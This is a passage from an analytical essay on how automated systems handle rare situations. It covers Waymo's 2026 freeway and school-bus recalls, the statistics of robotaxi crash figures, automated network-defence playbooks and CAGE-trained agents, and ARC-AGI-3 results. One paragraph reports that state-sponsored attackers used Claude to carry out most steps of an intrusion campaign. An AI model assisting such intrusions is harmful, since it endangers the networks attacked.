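Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Semafor's *Waymo's self-driving cars to operate on highways for first time* (2025) noted that highways are easier for AI than streets because the signs and lanes are clear, although accidents there are more likely to kill. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* quotes Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, as calling freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" at scale and without a human backup. I think both remarks describe the same situation, in which an ordinary mile of freeway is close to a closed environment and the exceptions are rare enough that a system gets little practice at them.

 

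On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo later described the incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars became aware of and responded to freeway closures.

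On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones closing off freeway lanes under construction. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of the zone, or both. The second cause would be a conflict between two rules that are each sensible alone, like the hospital robot's rules about people and fire alarms. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade said that during a ride that month his car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it.

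Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detected it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to assist a car that had entered a zone. It began returning cars to the freeways on 25 June, according to its filing, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July.

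The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. The DMV cited an incident on 5 November in which three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to overtake Highway Patrol cars conducting a traffic break. According to Rivers, it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

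Also on 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could operate, to reduce their exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes coned off for construction, according to a Reuters report in Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*. The DMV's statement describes three cars entering a closure on 5 November, while Waymo's filing describes three doing so on 9 November. These may be separate incidents, or one incident with conflicting dates.

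On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any California freeway. It called the vehicles an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones with construction workers and equipment present. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department imposed the ban by adding a restriction to Waymo's permit. When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo said that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo planned to continue testing with a trained specialist in the car.

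Waymo announced two more recalls on 20 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and its only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo said it was still working on the closed-lane remedy, and Rivers reported the same on 30 November, although the journalist Andrew Hawkins had suggested in an interview for KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that Waymo had already sent out software to address these problems. The DMV will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. There were no reports by the end of November that the department had done so.

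### What the repeated fixes are evidence of

The filings describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones: six in Phoenix, seven in May and eleven in the autumn. These counts don't show whether the June update helped, because they don't account for miles driven. Waymo was expanding its freeway service, which reached Miami in May and Austin in September, so the number of entries per mile may have fallen. The autumn incidents do show that the update left a gap that neither Waymo's testing nor three months of renewed service had led the company to close.

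Waymo's engineers knew about construction zones and had written software for them, so a sceptic could reasonably call these failures ordinary defects in a new product rather than responses to novel situations. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's explanation that a car may enter a closed lane in "unusual circumstances". A specification with a coarse entry for construction zones can still miss some of them, because contractors lay out cones in many ways and a patrol car can close a lane with no cones at all. Whether the missed layout is called a defect or a novel situation, the designers learned about it from driving on public roads.

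The entries also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, as one would expect of cars that run the same software and share its gaps. A road crew can therefore find several cars in its closure.

### The officer behind the traffic

The other November recall concerns intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand, and follows a collision on 8 May. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes the sequence:

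1. The car recognised the officer's signal to stop and stopped before the line.
2. While it waited, crossing traffic hid the officer from its sensors.
3. The space ahead cleared, and the car moved off, though the officer had not signalled it to go.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind the traffic blocking its view.

Waymo found that the software did not reliably keep following the officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight, even though everything it needed had been in view of its sensors a few moments earlier. A routine that responds only to the present view can't distinguish between an officer being hidden by a lorry and there being no officer at the intersection.

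The obvious fix is for the car to remember the instruction, but someone has to decide for how long. If the officer finishes and walks away behind a bus, a car that waits for the same officer to signal will wait indefinitely. A human driver would notice the other cars moving normally again and would probably infer that the officer had gone.

Waymo finished this update on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280. The recall covers intersections, so the update might not have helped a car on a freeway even if it worked perfectly. In both places, however, the task was to understand that an officer wanted traffic to stay back.

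### School buses and floods

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and must stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. Waymo's cars had a rule for this and another against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the two rules came into conflict. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The rule about priority vehicles stayed the same but used the new predictions. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove past the stop arm.

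Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November it updated the cars to prioritise staying stopped for the bus, and in December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. According to The Straits Times, most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove in. So it perceived the hazard adequately but chose the wrong action. The same day, Waymo changed the maps and added weather-related controls to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles while it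 worked on a permanent remedy. The road restrictions were apparently not enough. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

Waymo can't exclude flooded roads directly unless it knows which roads are flooded, so these restrictions exclude conditions that tend to accompany floods. Where the forecast or the map is wrong, the car must again rely on the behaviour that failed. The closed-lane restriction of 6 November has the same limitation.

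### What the crash figures measure

Waymo, however, claims to be much safer than human drivers. Rivers gives the company's figure as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* gives earlier figures of 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer that injured a pedestrian.

Such figures come from dividing a fleet's crashes of a given severity by the miles it has driven and comparing the result with a rate for human drivers, called the benchmark. The estimate is more precise when there are more crashes. If a fleet had one serious crash when 20 would be expected at the human rate, the reduction would be 95 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 72 to 99.9 per cent. If it had 10 when 200 would be expected, the reduction would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between 91 and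 98 per cent.

Waymo's driverless cars have not yet covered enough miles to show much about their fatality rate. Semafor put their total at over 100 million miles in November 2025. Even if none of those miles had involved a death, the rule of three would only show that the fatality rate was below about 3 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly three times the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

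A fair human benchmark also has to come from similar roads, because city streets have different crashes from rural highways. Human drivers leave many small collisions unreported, which makes them look safer than they are unless the analyst corrects for it. But the human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a robotaxi's advantage over a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable benchmarks, but the comparison is of its own cars, and CBS News describes the earlier figures as coming from the company's own data. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving cars should have to meet a higher standard than human drivers.

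Waymo's public service ran only on city streets until November 2025, so the earlier low crash figures are evidence about city driving and should not be applied to freeways. Its cars had driven millions of miles on freeways in tests, but that is a small part of the 100 million miles those figures cover.

### How both can be true

None of these doubts is large enough to account for all of a 91 or 95 per cent reduction. But a car can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail repeatedly in unusual situations.

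One reason is that most of the failures were not crashes, so they add nothing to a crash rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven autumn entries into closed lanes, and no collisions from the school-bus behaviour. These failures may still have been dangerous, since whether a car in a closed lane hits someone depends partly on where the crew is standing.

Another reason is that the average consists almost entirely of ordinary driving. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have 2 serious crashes per million trips, and that a certain rare situation comes up once per million trips. Human drivers mishandle it one time in 100, the robotaxi mishandles it every time, and one in 20 mishandled cases ends in a serious crash. Suppose also that the robotaxi has 0.05 serious crashes per million trips from everything else.

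The rare situation adds 1 × 1/20, or another 0.05, for a total of 0.1 serious crashes per million robotaxi trips, 95 per cent fewer than human drivers have. But in the rare situation the robotaxi is 100 times worse than human drivers, and half of its serious crashes happen there.

Waymo provides over half a million trips a week. At that rate, a one-in-a-million-trip situation comes up about every two weeks. Somebody who makes two car trips a day would meet it about once in 1,400 years, so a human driver has almost never experienced such a situation either, and has to cope with it as Hogan coped with the traffic break. There are also many kinds of rare situation. With 100 kinds, each as rare as this one, the fleet would meet about seven a day. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says the cars meet situations they "have no script to handle" as the company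 expands.

The two records also have different causes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Waymo as crediting its cars with reducing the crashes that result from "human impairment, distraction, or error". A computer doesn't drink or look at a phone, which helps on every trip but doesn't help a car that has misinterpreted a row of cones.

Neither record can settle whether the DMV was right to impose the ban. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways overall, the ban may push some passengers into more dangerous cars, but the figures from city streets don't show that they are safer on freeways. Passengers and other drivers would benefit from a lower average risk, while much of the risk from cars entering closed lanes falls on road workers and police officers, who go onto the road because they believe it is closed.

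## Defending computer networks

Someone breaking into a computer network is usually trying to fool its defences, whereas the contractors who coned off lanes on US 101 weren't trying to fool a Waymo. Intruders may buy the same security software as the victim, install it in a laboratory and attack it until something gets through. If a detector catches 99.9 per cent of the variations on a known attack, and each attempt is independent, an intruder who tries 5,000 variations has a chance of 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99 per cent, of finding at least one that works. That variation will probably work on every network with the same detector.

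A low failure rate is less reassuring in network security than in driving. The Good–Turing estimate and the rule of three both assume that cases arise independently of the routine that has to handle them. This is roughly true of road cones, but an intruder picks a case because the routine cannot handle it. A long record without break-ins is evidence only about the intruders who have tried so far.

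In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists other advantages that attackers have, including the freedom to choose whom to attack, when, and to what end. He gives just as many arguments in favour of defenders, who can design their own network and monitor it, and concludes that there is no single answer to which side AI will help more.

The network also keeps changing, and each new device or update alters what ordinary traffic looks like. Roads change too, but an intruder with an administrator's account can change the network deliberately, for example by switching off the logs that the defence relies on. If the defence learns from what it observes, an attacker could teach it to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary, as Axelsson warns in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. For example, the attacker could send out slightly more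 data each night for a month before stealing the whole database.

### An emergency that looks like a theft

Many security teams write *response playbooks*, which are procedures for dealing with particular types of alert. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, note that some playbooks already in use recognise the signature of an attack and then isolate a computer, or reinstall its software from a clean copy, without involving a person. Suppose a hospital has a playbook of this kind for data theft:

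1. *Alert.* A detector raises an alert when a server sends out far more data than usual.
2. *Enrich.* Software looks up which account is sending the data, what the data are, where they are going and whether anyone has used that destination before.
3. *Match.* If an account with wide access is sending sensitive data to a new destination outside working hours, the playbook labels the event "data theft".
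4. *Isolate.* The playbook cuts the server off from the network and disables the account.

One Saturday night, the storage system that holds the patient records begins to fail. The engineer on call phones her manager, who tells her to copy everything to a new cloud provider before more disks fail. She logs in from home at 2 a.m. and starts the copy. The server normally sends out less than 2 gigabytes an hour and is now sending 400, so the detector raises an alert. The enrichment step correctly reports that an administrator's account is sending patient records, at night, to an address that nobody at the hospital has used before. This matches the playbook's conditions, so the playbook isolates the server. The copy stops halfway, the disks keep failing, and the engineer can no longer log in.

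An intruder with the engineer's stolen password would have produced the same records. Only a phone call distinguishes the two cases, and it isn't in any database the playbook uses. A colleague could have settled the matter by calling the manager. The hospital robot had the same difficulty with the plank.

Exempting transfers that have an approved change request is the obvious fix, but an intruder with an administrator's account may be able to file and approve the request. A hospital that adds an exception for guide dogs to its robot's rules doesn't face an adversary trying to exploit it. In a network, an intruder can learn what to imitate from any exception that spares a real emergency. A list of approved destinations would be harder to abuse, but it wouldn't have helped the engineer, because nobody had a reason to add the new provider before the disks failed.

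### Sommer and Paxson's argument

The hospital could instead install software that learns what normal traffic looks like. Axelsson distinguishes *signature detection*, which searches for patterns already identified as attacks, from *anomaly detection*, which flags whatever is unusual. Anomaly detection is attractive because it might catch attacks that nobody anticipated. Yet Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, found hardly any learning-based detectors in real use, although machine learning was doing well at filtering spam and recommending products. Security teams instead used Snort, a program that matches traffic against signatures.

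Part of Sommer and Paxson's explanation is that machine learning is better at finding things similar to what it has seen than at finding new things. A spam filter trains on examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of ordinary traffic and has to treat everything else as an attack. They call this a closed-world assumption, and it is close to Reiter's rule for databases, under which any statement not recorded as true is taken to be false. They accept that the assumption can work well if the model of normal traffic is very precise or if mistakes do little harm.

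Mistakes in network defence usually do more harm than a bad book recommendation, which loses a shop almost nothing. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a company can lose its customer records if an intrusion is missed.

A precise model of normal traffic is also hard to build because traffic is very uneven, even when averaged over longer periods. Sommer and Paxson point to measurements of an Ethernet network from August 1989 that look about equally jagged at every scale from a hundredth of a second to 100 seconds. In traffic of this kind, the variance of an average over *m* intervals shrinks only in proportion to *m*^−β, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.4, averaging over 10,000 intervals of a hundredth of a second makes the typical fluctuation only about six times smaller, compared with 100 times smaller if the traffic in each interval were independent of the rest. A detector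 may therefore need to average over a long time to get a stable measure of normal traffic.

Even a perfect anomaly detector wouldn't solve the hospital's problem. The detector correctly flagged the engineer's copy as unusual, but somebody still has to find out whether an anomaly is an attack.

Finally, Sommer and Paxson worried that researchers could not easily find out whether a detector works. Companies seldom publish their traffic because it contains private messages, and people can label attacks in recorded traffic only if somebody noticed them.

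Learning-based detectors are no longer rare. A 2023 report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, written with the Alan Turing Institute, says that governments and security organisations had been investing in AI-powered intrusion detection for years before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Interpretation has also become easier. A 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes AI tools that sort alerts and draft possible responses for analysts. Such a tool might connect the copy to a message about failing disks, but not if the engineer had only mentioned them by phone. For evaluation, researchers can now generate labelled attacks in simulated networks, but they then have to show that the simulation resembles a real network.

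The points about the consequences of errors and uneven traffic have held up better because they concern networks rather than any particular algorithm. CSET found that most uses of AI still only did detection and left people to choose the response.

### One alarm in a hundred

Errors are especially costly because attacks are so rare compared with ordinary events. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises:

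- 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

The probability that an alarm is true is 9.9/1,009.9, or about 1 per cent. Someone who concludes from "99 per cent detection" that an alarm is probably right commits the *base-rate fallacy* by ignoring how rare attacks are.

Catching every attack would barely help, since it would add only a tenth of a true alarm a day. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Axelsson reached a similar figure in 2000 for a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which came from intrusions. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66 per cent of alarms would be true. With 70 per cent detection, which he considered more realistic, 58 per cent would be true.

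Axelsson was mainly concerned about the person reading the alarms. Nobody had studied how false alarms affect operators in computer security, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. A playbook has the opposite problem, because it responds to the thousandth false alarm of the day just as it did to the first. If each alarm concerned a different machine on a network of 2,000, a playbook that isolated those machines would disconnect half the network every day to respond to ten real events.

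The usual remedy is to require several signs of an attack before acting, which is the purpose of the enrichment step. The odds that an event is malicious start at about 1 to 100,000. An alarm multiplies them by 0.99/0.001, or 990, raising them to about 1 to 101. If a second detector with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its false alarms are independent of the first one's, the odds rise by another factor of 990 to nearly 10 to 1. About 91 per cent of these double alarms would then be true.

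But the false alarms may not be independent. An emergency migration involves a large transfer, a new destination, an odd hour and a powerful account, so it sets off every check together. Suppose half of the harmless events that trigger the first detector also trigger the second. The second alarm then only about doubles the odds of a real attack, and 98 per cent of double alarms are still false.

Whether false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to them. If it only asks the user to enter a password again, a hundred false alarms for each true one may be acceptable. At that ratio, isolating a machine makes sense only if it prevents a loss at least a hundred times as large as the harm of isolating one by mistake. That may be true for an employee's laptop, but it is unlikely for a server that holds patient records.

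### Defenders trained in simulation

Researchers have tried to replace hand-written playbooks with software that learns when to isolate a machine, restore it or leave it alone. They mostly use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program plays through many attacks, receives a penalty for each bad outcome, and adjusts its choices to reduce the total penalty. A company can't let an untrained program practise on its live network, and copies of networks are slow. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) cites an experiment in which one practice attack on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that speed, a million attacks one after another would take roughly 40 to 60 years.

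So the programs train in simulations. The most widely used come from the CAGE challenges, a series of contests organised by a defence research partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Scores are penalties, so zero is perfect. In the first contest, the winner's average score was −8.09 or better in every test setting. A program loses 10 points for each step with a compromised operational server, and *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers that on average the server was never compromised. The average does not quite establish this, since a few bad games among a thousand good ones could leave it almost unchanged.

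The second contest used a network of 13 computers in three sections. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), the defending agent sees only 52 bits of information, four for each computer. It faces one of two scripted attackers. B-line takes the shortest route to the operational server, while Meander takes over everything in one section before moving to the next. The winner, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57 in total over six settings, compared with about −2,000 for random actions. The review *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) concluded that reinforcement learning was a suitable candidate for network defence but needed testing in more complex scenarios.

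Other researchers then changed the network or the attacker without retraining the agents. *Beyond CAGE* reports the runner-up's results, and King, Bowman and Huang (2025) report the rest in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

| Change | Defender | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four user computers swap identities | Runner-up | −57.1 | −166.2 |
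| Two servers swap identities | Runner-up | −57.1 | −172.3 |
| Attacker gains extra routes | Runner-up | −57.1 | −71.2 |
| Meander may attack the same computer twice (longest games only) | Runner-up | −19.5 | −26.8 |
| All computers renumbered | Graph agent that needs a fixed order | −57.3 | −1,950.7 |
| All computers renumbered | Graph agents that accept any order | −60.1 and −62.1 | Within 2 per cent of before |

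The swaps do so much damage because each group of four bits belongs to a particular computer. During training, the runner-up agent learned, for example, which decoy works on which server. A decoy has to suit the server's operating system, so after the swap the agent set up decoys that no longer fitted. A human administrator would expect to check the labels after such a change, but the agent identified each computer only by the position of its bits.

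*Beyond CAGE* considers the swaps unlikely, since defenders usually know some facts about each machine. Extra routes are more realistic, because few companies know every path through their own network, but the loss from them was only about 25 per cent. Even the weakened agents did much better than a simple rule that restores any computer with an alert. The rule's score hardly changed from one network to another, but it lost 193 points in the longest games against Meander alone.

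The modified Meander is a worse attacker than the original because it wastes turns on computers that it already controls. The simple rule scored 10 per cent better against it, but the runner-up scored 38 per cent worse, apparently because it had adapted to the original attacker's behaviour. King and colleagues found a more extreme case when they made each attacker skip about half its turns. Against one of these slower attackers, the Cardiff agent's score became 1,982 per cent worse. The agent contains one specialist program for B-line and another for Meander, and it used the wrong one because it misidentified a slow Meander as B-line.

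King and colleagues represent the network as a graph, with computers as nodes and their connections as edges. Their better agents apply the same calculation to each node and its neighbours, so the design does not fix the order or number of computers. These agents kept their scores after the renumbering and scored only slightly lower when one computer was added or removed. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) proposes extensions to existing agents for the same purpose.

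This is real progress, but it works by including a known kind of change in the specification, much as Boult and colleagues would predict. When King and colleagues added eight user computers at once, their agents had difficulty, partly because there was much more to attack.

The fourth CAGE contest generates a new network for every game, and five agents each defend part of it. King and colleagues' entry came fifth, the highest place for an agent that didn't use heuristics. The organisers thought the other learning entries did poorly mainly because they couldn't adapt to the changing networks.

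Rice and colleagues later re-ran the two defenders from this contest whose code is public, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, which scored −191 and −131. They then adjusted the scripted attacker, without giving it new actions, so that it broke into computers faster and returned more often to those it already controlled to do damage. The scores fell to −1,116 and −843, about six times the original losses.

Some of the added loss would happen to any defender because the new attacker is more destructive, but much of it was avoidable. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor, a short script that could see which computers the attacker actually held and order the agents to restore them. It recovered 67 per cent of the added loss for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL. A human supervisor would never have such complete information, so these figures indicate the value of better information rather than how well a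 person would do.

The supervisor did this well only when it waited for an agent to finish its current task, because the simulator silently discards any order sent to a busy agent. When the supervisor did not wait, only 36 per cent of its orders to H-MARL took effect and the share of the loss it recovered fell to 14 per cent. A person in the same position could press the override button and wrongly believe it had worked.

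Rice and colleagues also found that the simulator deducts a point for each order to restore a computer, even if it discards the order. The tables of rewards in the contest's instructions omit this penalty, although it accounts for 41 per cent of KEEP's losses. The published loss function was incomplete even though people wrote the whole simulation.

None of this is experience of defending real networks. CSET found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023, and Rice and colleagues knew of no defender in production that used reinforcement learning to choose its responses. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, says its research has shown that autonomous defence is feasible on "real" representative networks, but this is a contractor's assessment of its own work. DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, says in its announcement of the fourth contest that the technology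 needs further research before it can be used operationally.

### Repairs that a test can check

Fixing software is more like a closed task than defending a network is. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source programs without human help. DARPA reported that the finalists' systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them.

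A system can demonstrate many such flaws by producing an input that crashes the program, and anyone can run that input to confirm the flaw. To check a patch, the system reruns the input and then runs the program's ordinary tests to see whether everything else still works. The program doesn't change in the meantime, and no intruder interferes. A failed attempt uses only computing time, so the system can keep trying until a patch passes.

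The hospital can't rehearse its response this way, because it would have to go through the same Saturday night twice, once with the server isolated and once without, and compare the results.

Patching still isn't completely closed, because the tests are only a proxy for what people want from the program. A patch might stop the crash by disabling a feature that no test covers, or block one dangerous input and let through a very similar one. Installing the patch on a working hospital system is a separate decision, and the tests don't show which old medical device depends on the behaviour the patch removes.

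### The argument from speed

The strongest argument for fully automating network defence is that people are too slow, since a review can't prevent damage that is complete before it ends. Suppose the number of machines an intruder controls doubles every five minutes. An automated playbook that responds in ten seconds can contain the attack while it is still on the first machine. An analyst who needs half an hour to read the alert, look up the background and decide will face 64 compromised machines. Hiring more analysts won't shorten the time each one needs to decide.

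There is good evidence that human responses can be too slow. On the night before the invasion of Ukraine, Russia released HermeticWiper, a program that makes computers unusable. CSET reports that engineers analysed it and supplied signatures for detecting it within hours, but that it was still disabling Ukrainian computers at least a month later.

AI appears to be making attackers faster. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be state-sponsored had used its Claude model to carry out most of the steps in an intrusion campaign, with people making a few important decisions. The Cipher Brief article cites an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell to a month in 2025 and to less than a day in 2026. The tracker projects that later in 2026 it will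 fall to an hour, and by 2028 to a minute.

The article adds that human review can be worthless even when there is time for it. A reviewer who can't follow the AI's reasoning tends to approve whatever it proposes, so the organisation accepts the delay without gaining any safety.

These figures support some kinds of automation more than others. If attackers take a day to exploit a flaw, a ten-minute review of a patch uses less than 1 per cent of the time available. If they took an hour, the review would use a sixth of it, and if they took a minute, the review would finish too late, but the one-hour and one-minute figures are projections. The case for automation is stronger for an intrusion already under way, which Rice and colleagues say can spread across machines in minutes.

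The fact that attackers have removed people from their decisions also doesn't mean that defenders should. Lohn counts defenders' need for reliability among the attackers' advantages. An attacking program succeeds if it gets into one machine out of 100, but a defending program that isolates 100 machines and is right about only one has stopped 99 people from working, and in a hospital it may have harmed patients.

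An intruder can exploit the automatic response itself. If the hospital's playbook isolates any server that seems to be leaking records, an intruder can make the hospital disconnect the server that runs intensive care by imitating a theft from it. A faster response leaves less time for anyone to notice the trick.

The Cipher Brief article concedes much of this. It asks for rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, and says that nobody has yet gathered the evidence needed to trust most autonomous systems of this kind. The security team can get some of the speed by approving a class of actions in advance, such as isolating any employee's laptop for up to fifteen minutes. A mistake then takes one person's laptop offline for at most fifteen minutes, and someone at the hospital still decides whether to disconnect intensive care.

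## Whether systems that learn and reason escape the limit

The hospital robot steered round a guide dog because its classifier had no class for dogs, and some of the defending agents in the CAGE contests failed as soon as researchers renumbered the computers. One objection is that only narrow routines fail this way. A current general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, learns from a vast range of material and can reason through a problem before answering. It could recognise a dog in the same corridor. It could also work out that the dog may suddenly stand up, and that a patient lying on the floor needs a nurse, although nobody wrote a rule for either case.

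This objection doesn't require the model to change its own program. If its trained network stays the same during use, it still literally meets the definition of a pre-specified routine. But its input can include the whole record of the task so far, including its own notes, whereas the robot had only the latest scan. Such a fixed mapping can contain a general method for finding out how unfamiliar things work. McCarthy's endless list of ways a boat might be unusable matters less if the program can detect water in the boat and identify a leak as a possible cause.

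### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this ability made up of 135 original video games without instructions. On each turn the player gets a picture of 64 by 64 coloured cells and replies with one action. Depending on the game, this can be one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what counts as winning.

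The player therefore has to infer which patches of colour are objects, what each action does to them, and what state ends the level, and then plan how to reach that state. Later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. On that basis, the foundation states that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, which doesn't mean that any one person can solve them all.

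If a typical successful player needs *h* actions for a level and the model needs *a*, the model scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the release in March 2026, at 0.5 per cent. A model that finished only the first level of each game, using three times as many actions as a person, would have scored 1/15 × 1/9, or 0.7 per cent.

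OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back. This harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condense long histories. In a run with this harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games.

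Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on OpenAI's harness with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that same harness. On OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which suggests that its main difficulty on the standard one was keeping track of what it had already worked out.

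Difficulty with pictures may also explain some of the poor scores in March. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 per cent on the private picture games, cleared every level of all five text versions, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The comparison is rough, because the public games are easier than the private ones and some of their logic can't be separated from the layout.

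A high score would mean less if Astra had practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier tests in the series, because Gemini 3 used their colour numbering without being told it. For the third test, the foundation kept 110 games private and made them unlike the public ones. It also found that harnesses written for known games don't carry over reliably. One raised Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimisation. That concern applies less to the 62.7 per cent score, because the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Outsiders still can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on look-alike games.

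### What the games leave out

Astra's scores are good evidence that a machine can do well in a situation its designers never thought of. But each game is a closed environment that the player doesn't know yet, like the new computer game in Alex's Notes whose buttons the player has to discover. A studio wrote the rules, and they don't change during play. ARC Prize likewise notes that the games' mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, and that the games don't represent the open-endedness of the real world.

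The player can also experiment. A lost game does no lasting harm, some moves can be undone, and the game does not advance until the model moves. Astra needed fewer experiments than most people, but it still learned the rules partly by trying things. A car that comes to an odd arrangement of cones can't drive between them to see whether the lane is closed. At 65 miles an hour, it also travels 290 metres during ten seconds of computation. It can slow down to gain time only if the traffic behind it slows down too.

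Learning on the job has a related limit. Zhu and colleagues describe how a car might deal with a deer if its training included none. The car flags the deer as unknown and takes a predefined safety action, such as slowing down. Later it groups such sightings into a new class and learns to recognise that class from one or a few examples. The car can then recognise later deer, but its response to the first depends on an action that its designers chose in advance. Learning the new class can also make the network worse at recognising classes it learned earlier, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Sharing what each car learns across a fleet reduces repeated failures but does not help with kinds of case that no car has met.

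### Half the time, or four times in five

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts a model's probability of success from that length. A model's *50 per cent horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and its *80 per cent horizon* is the length at which the curve predicts an 80 per cent chance.

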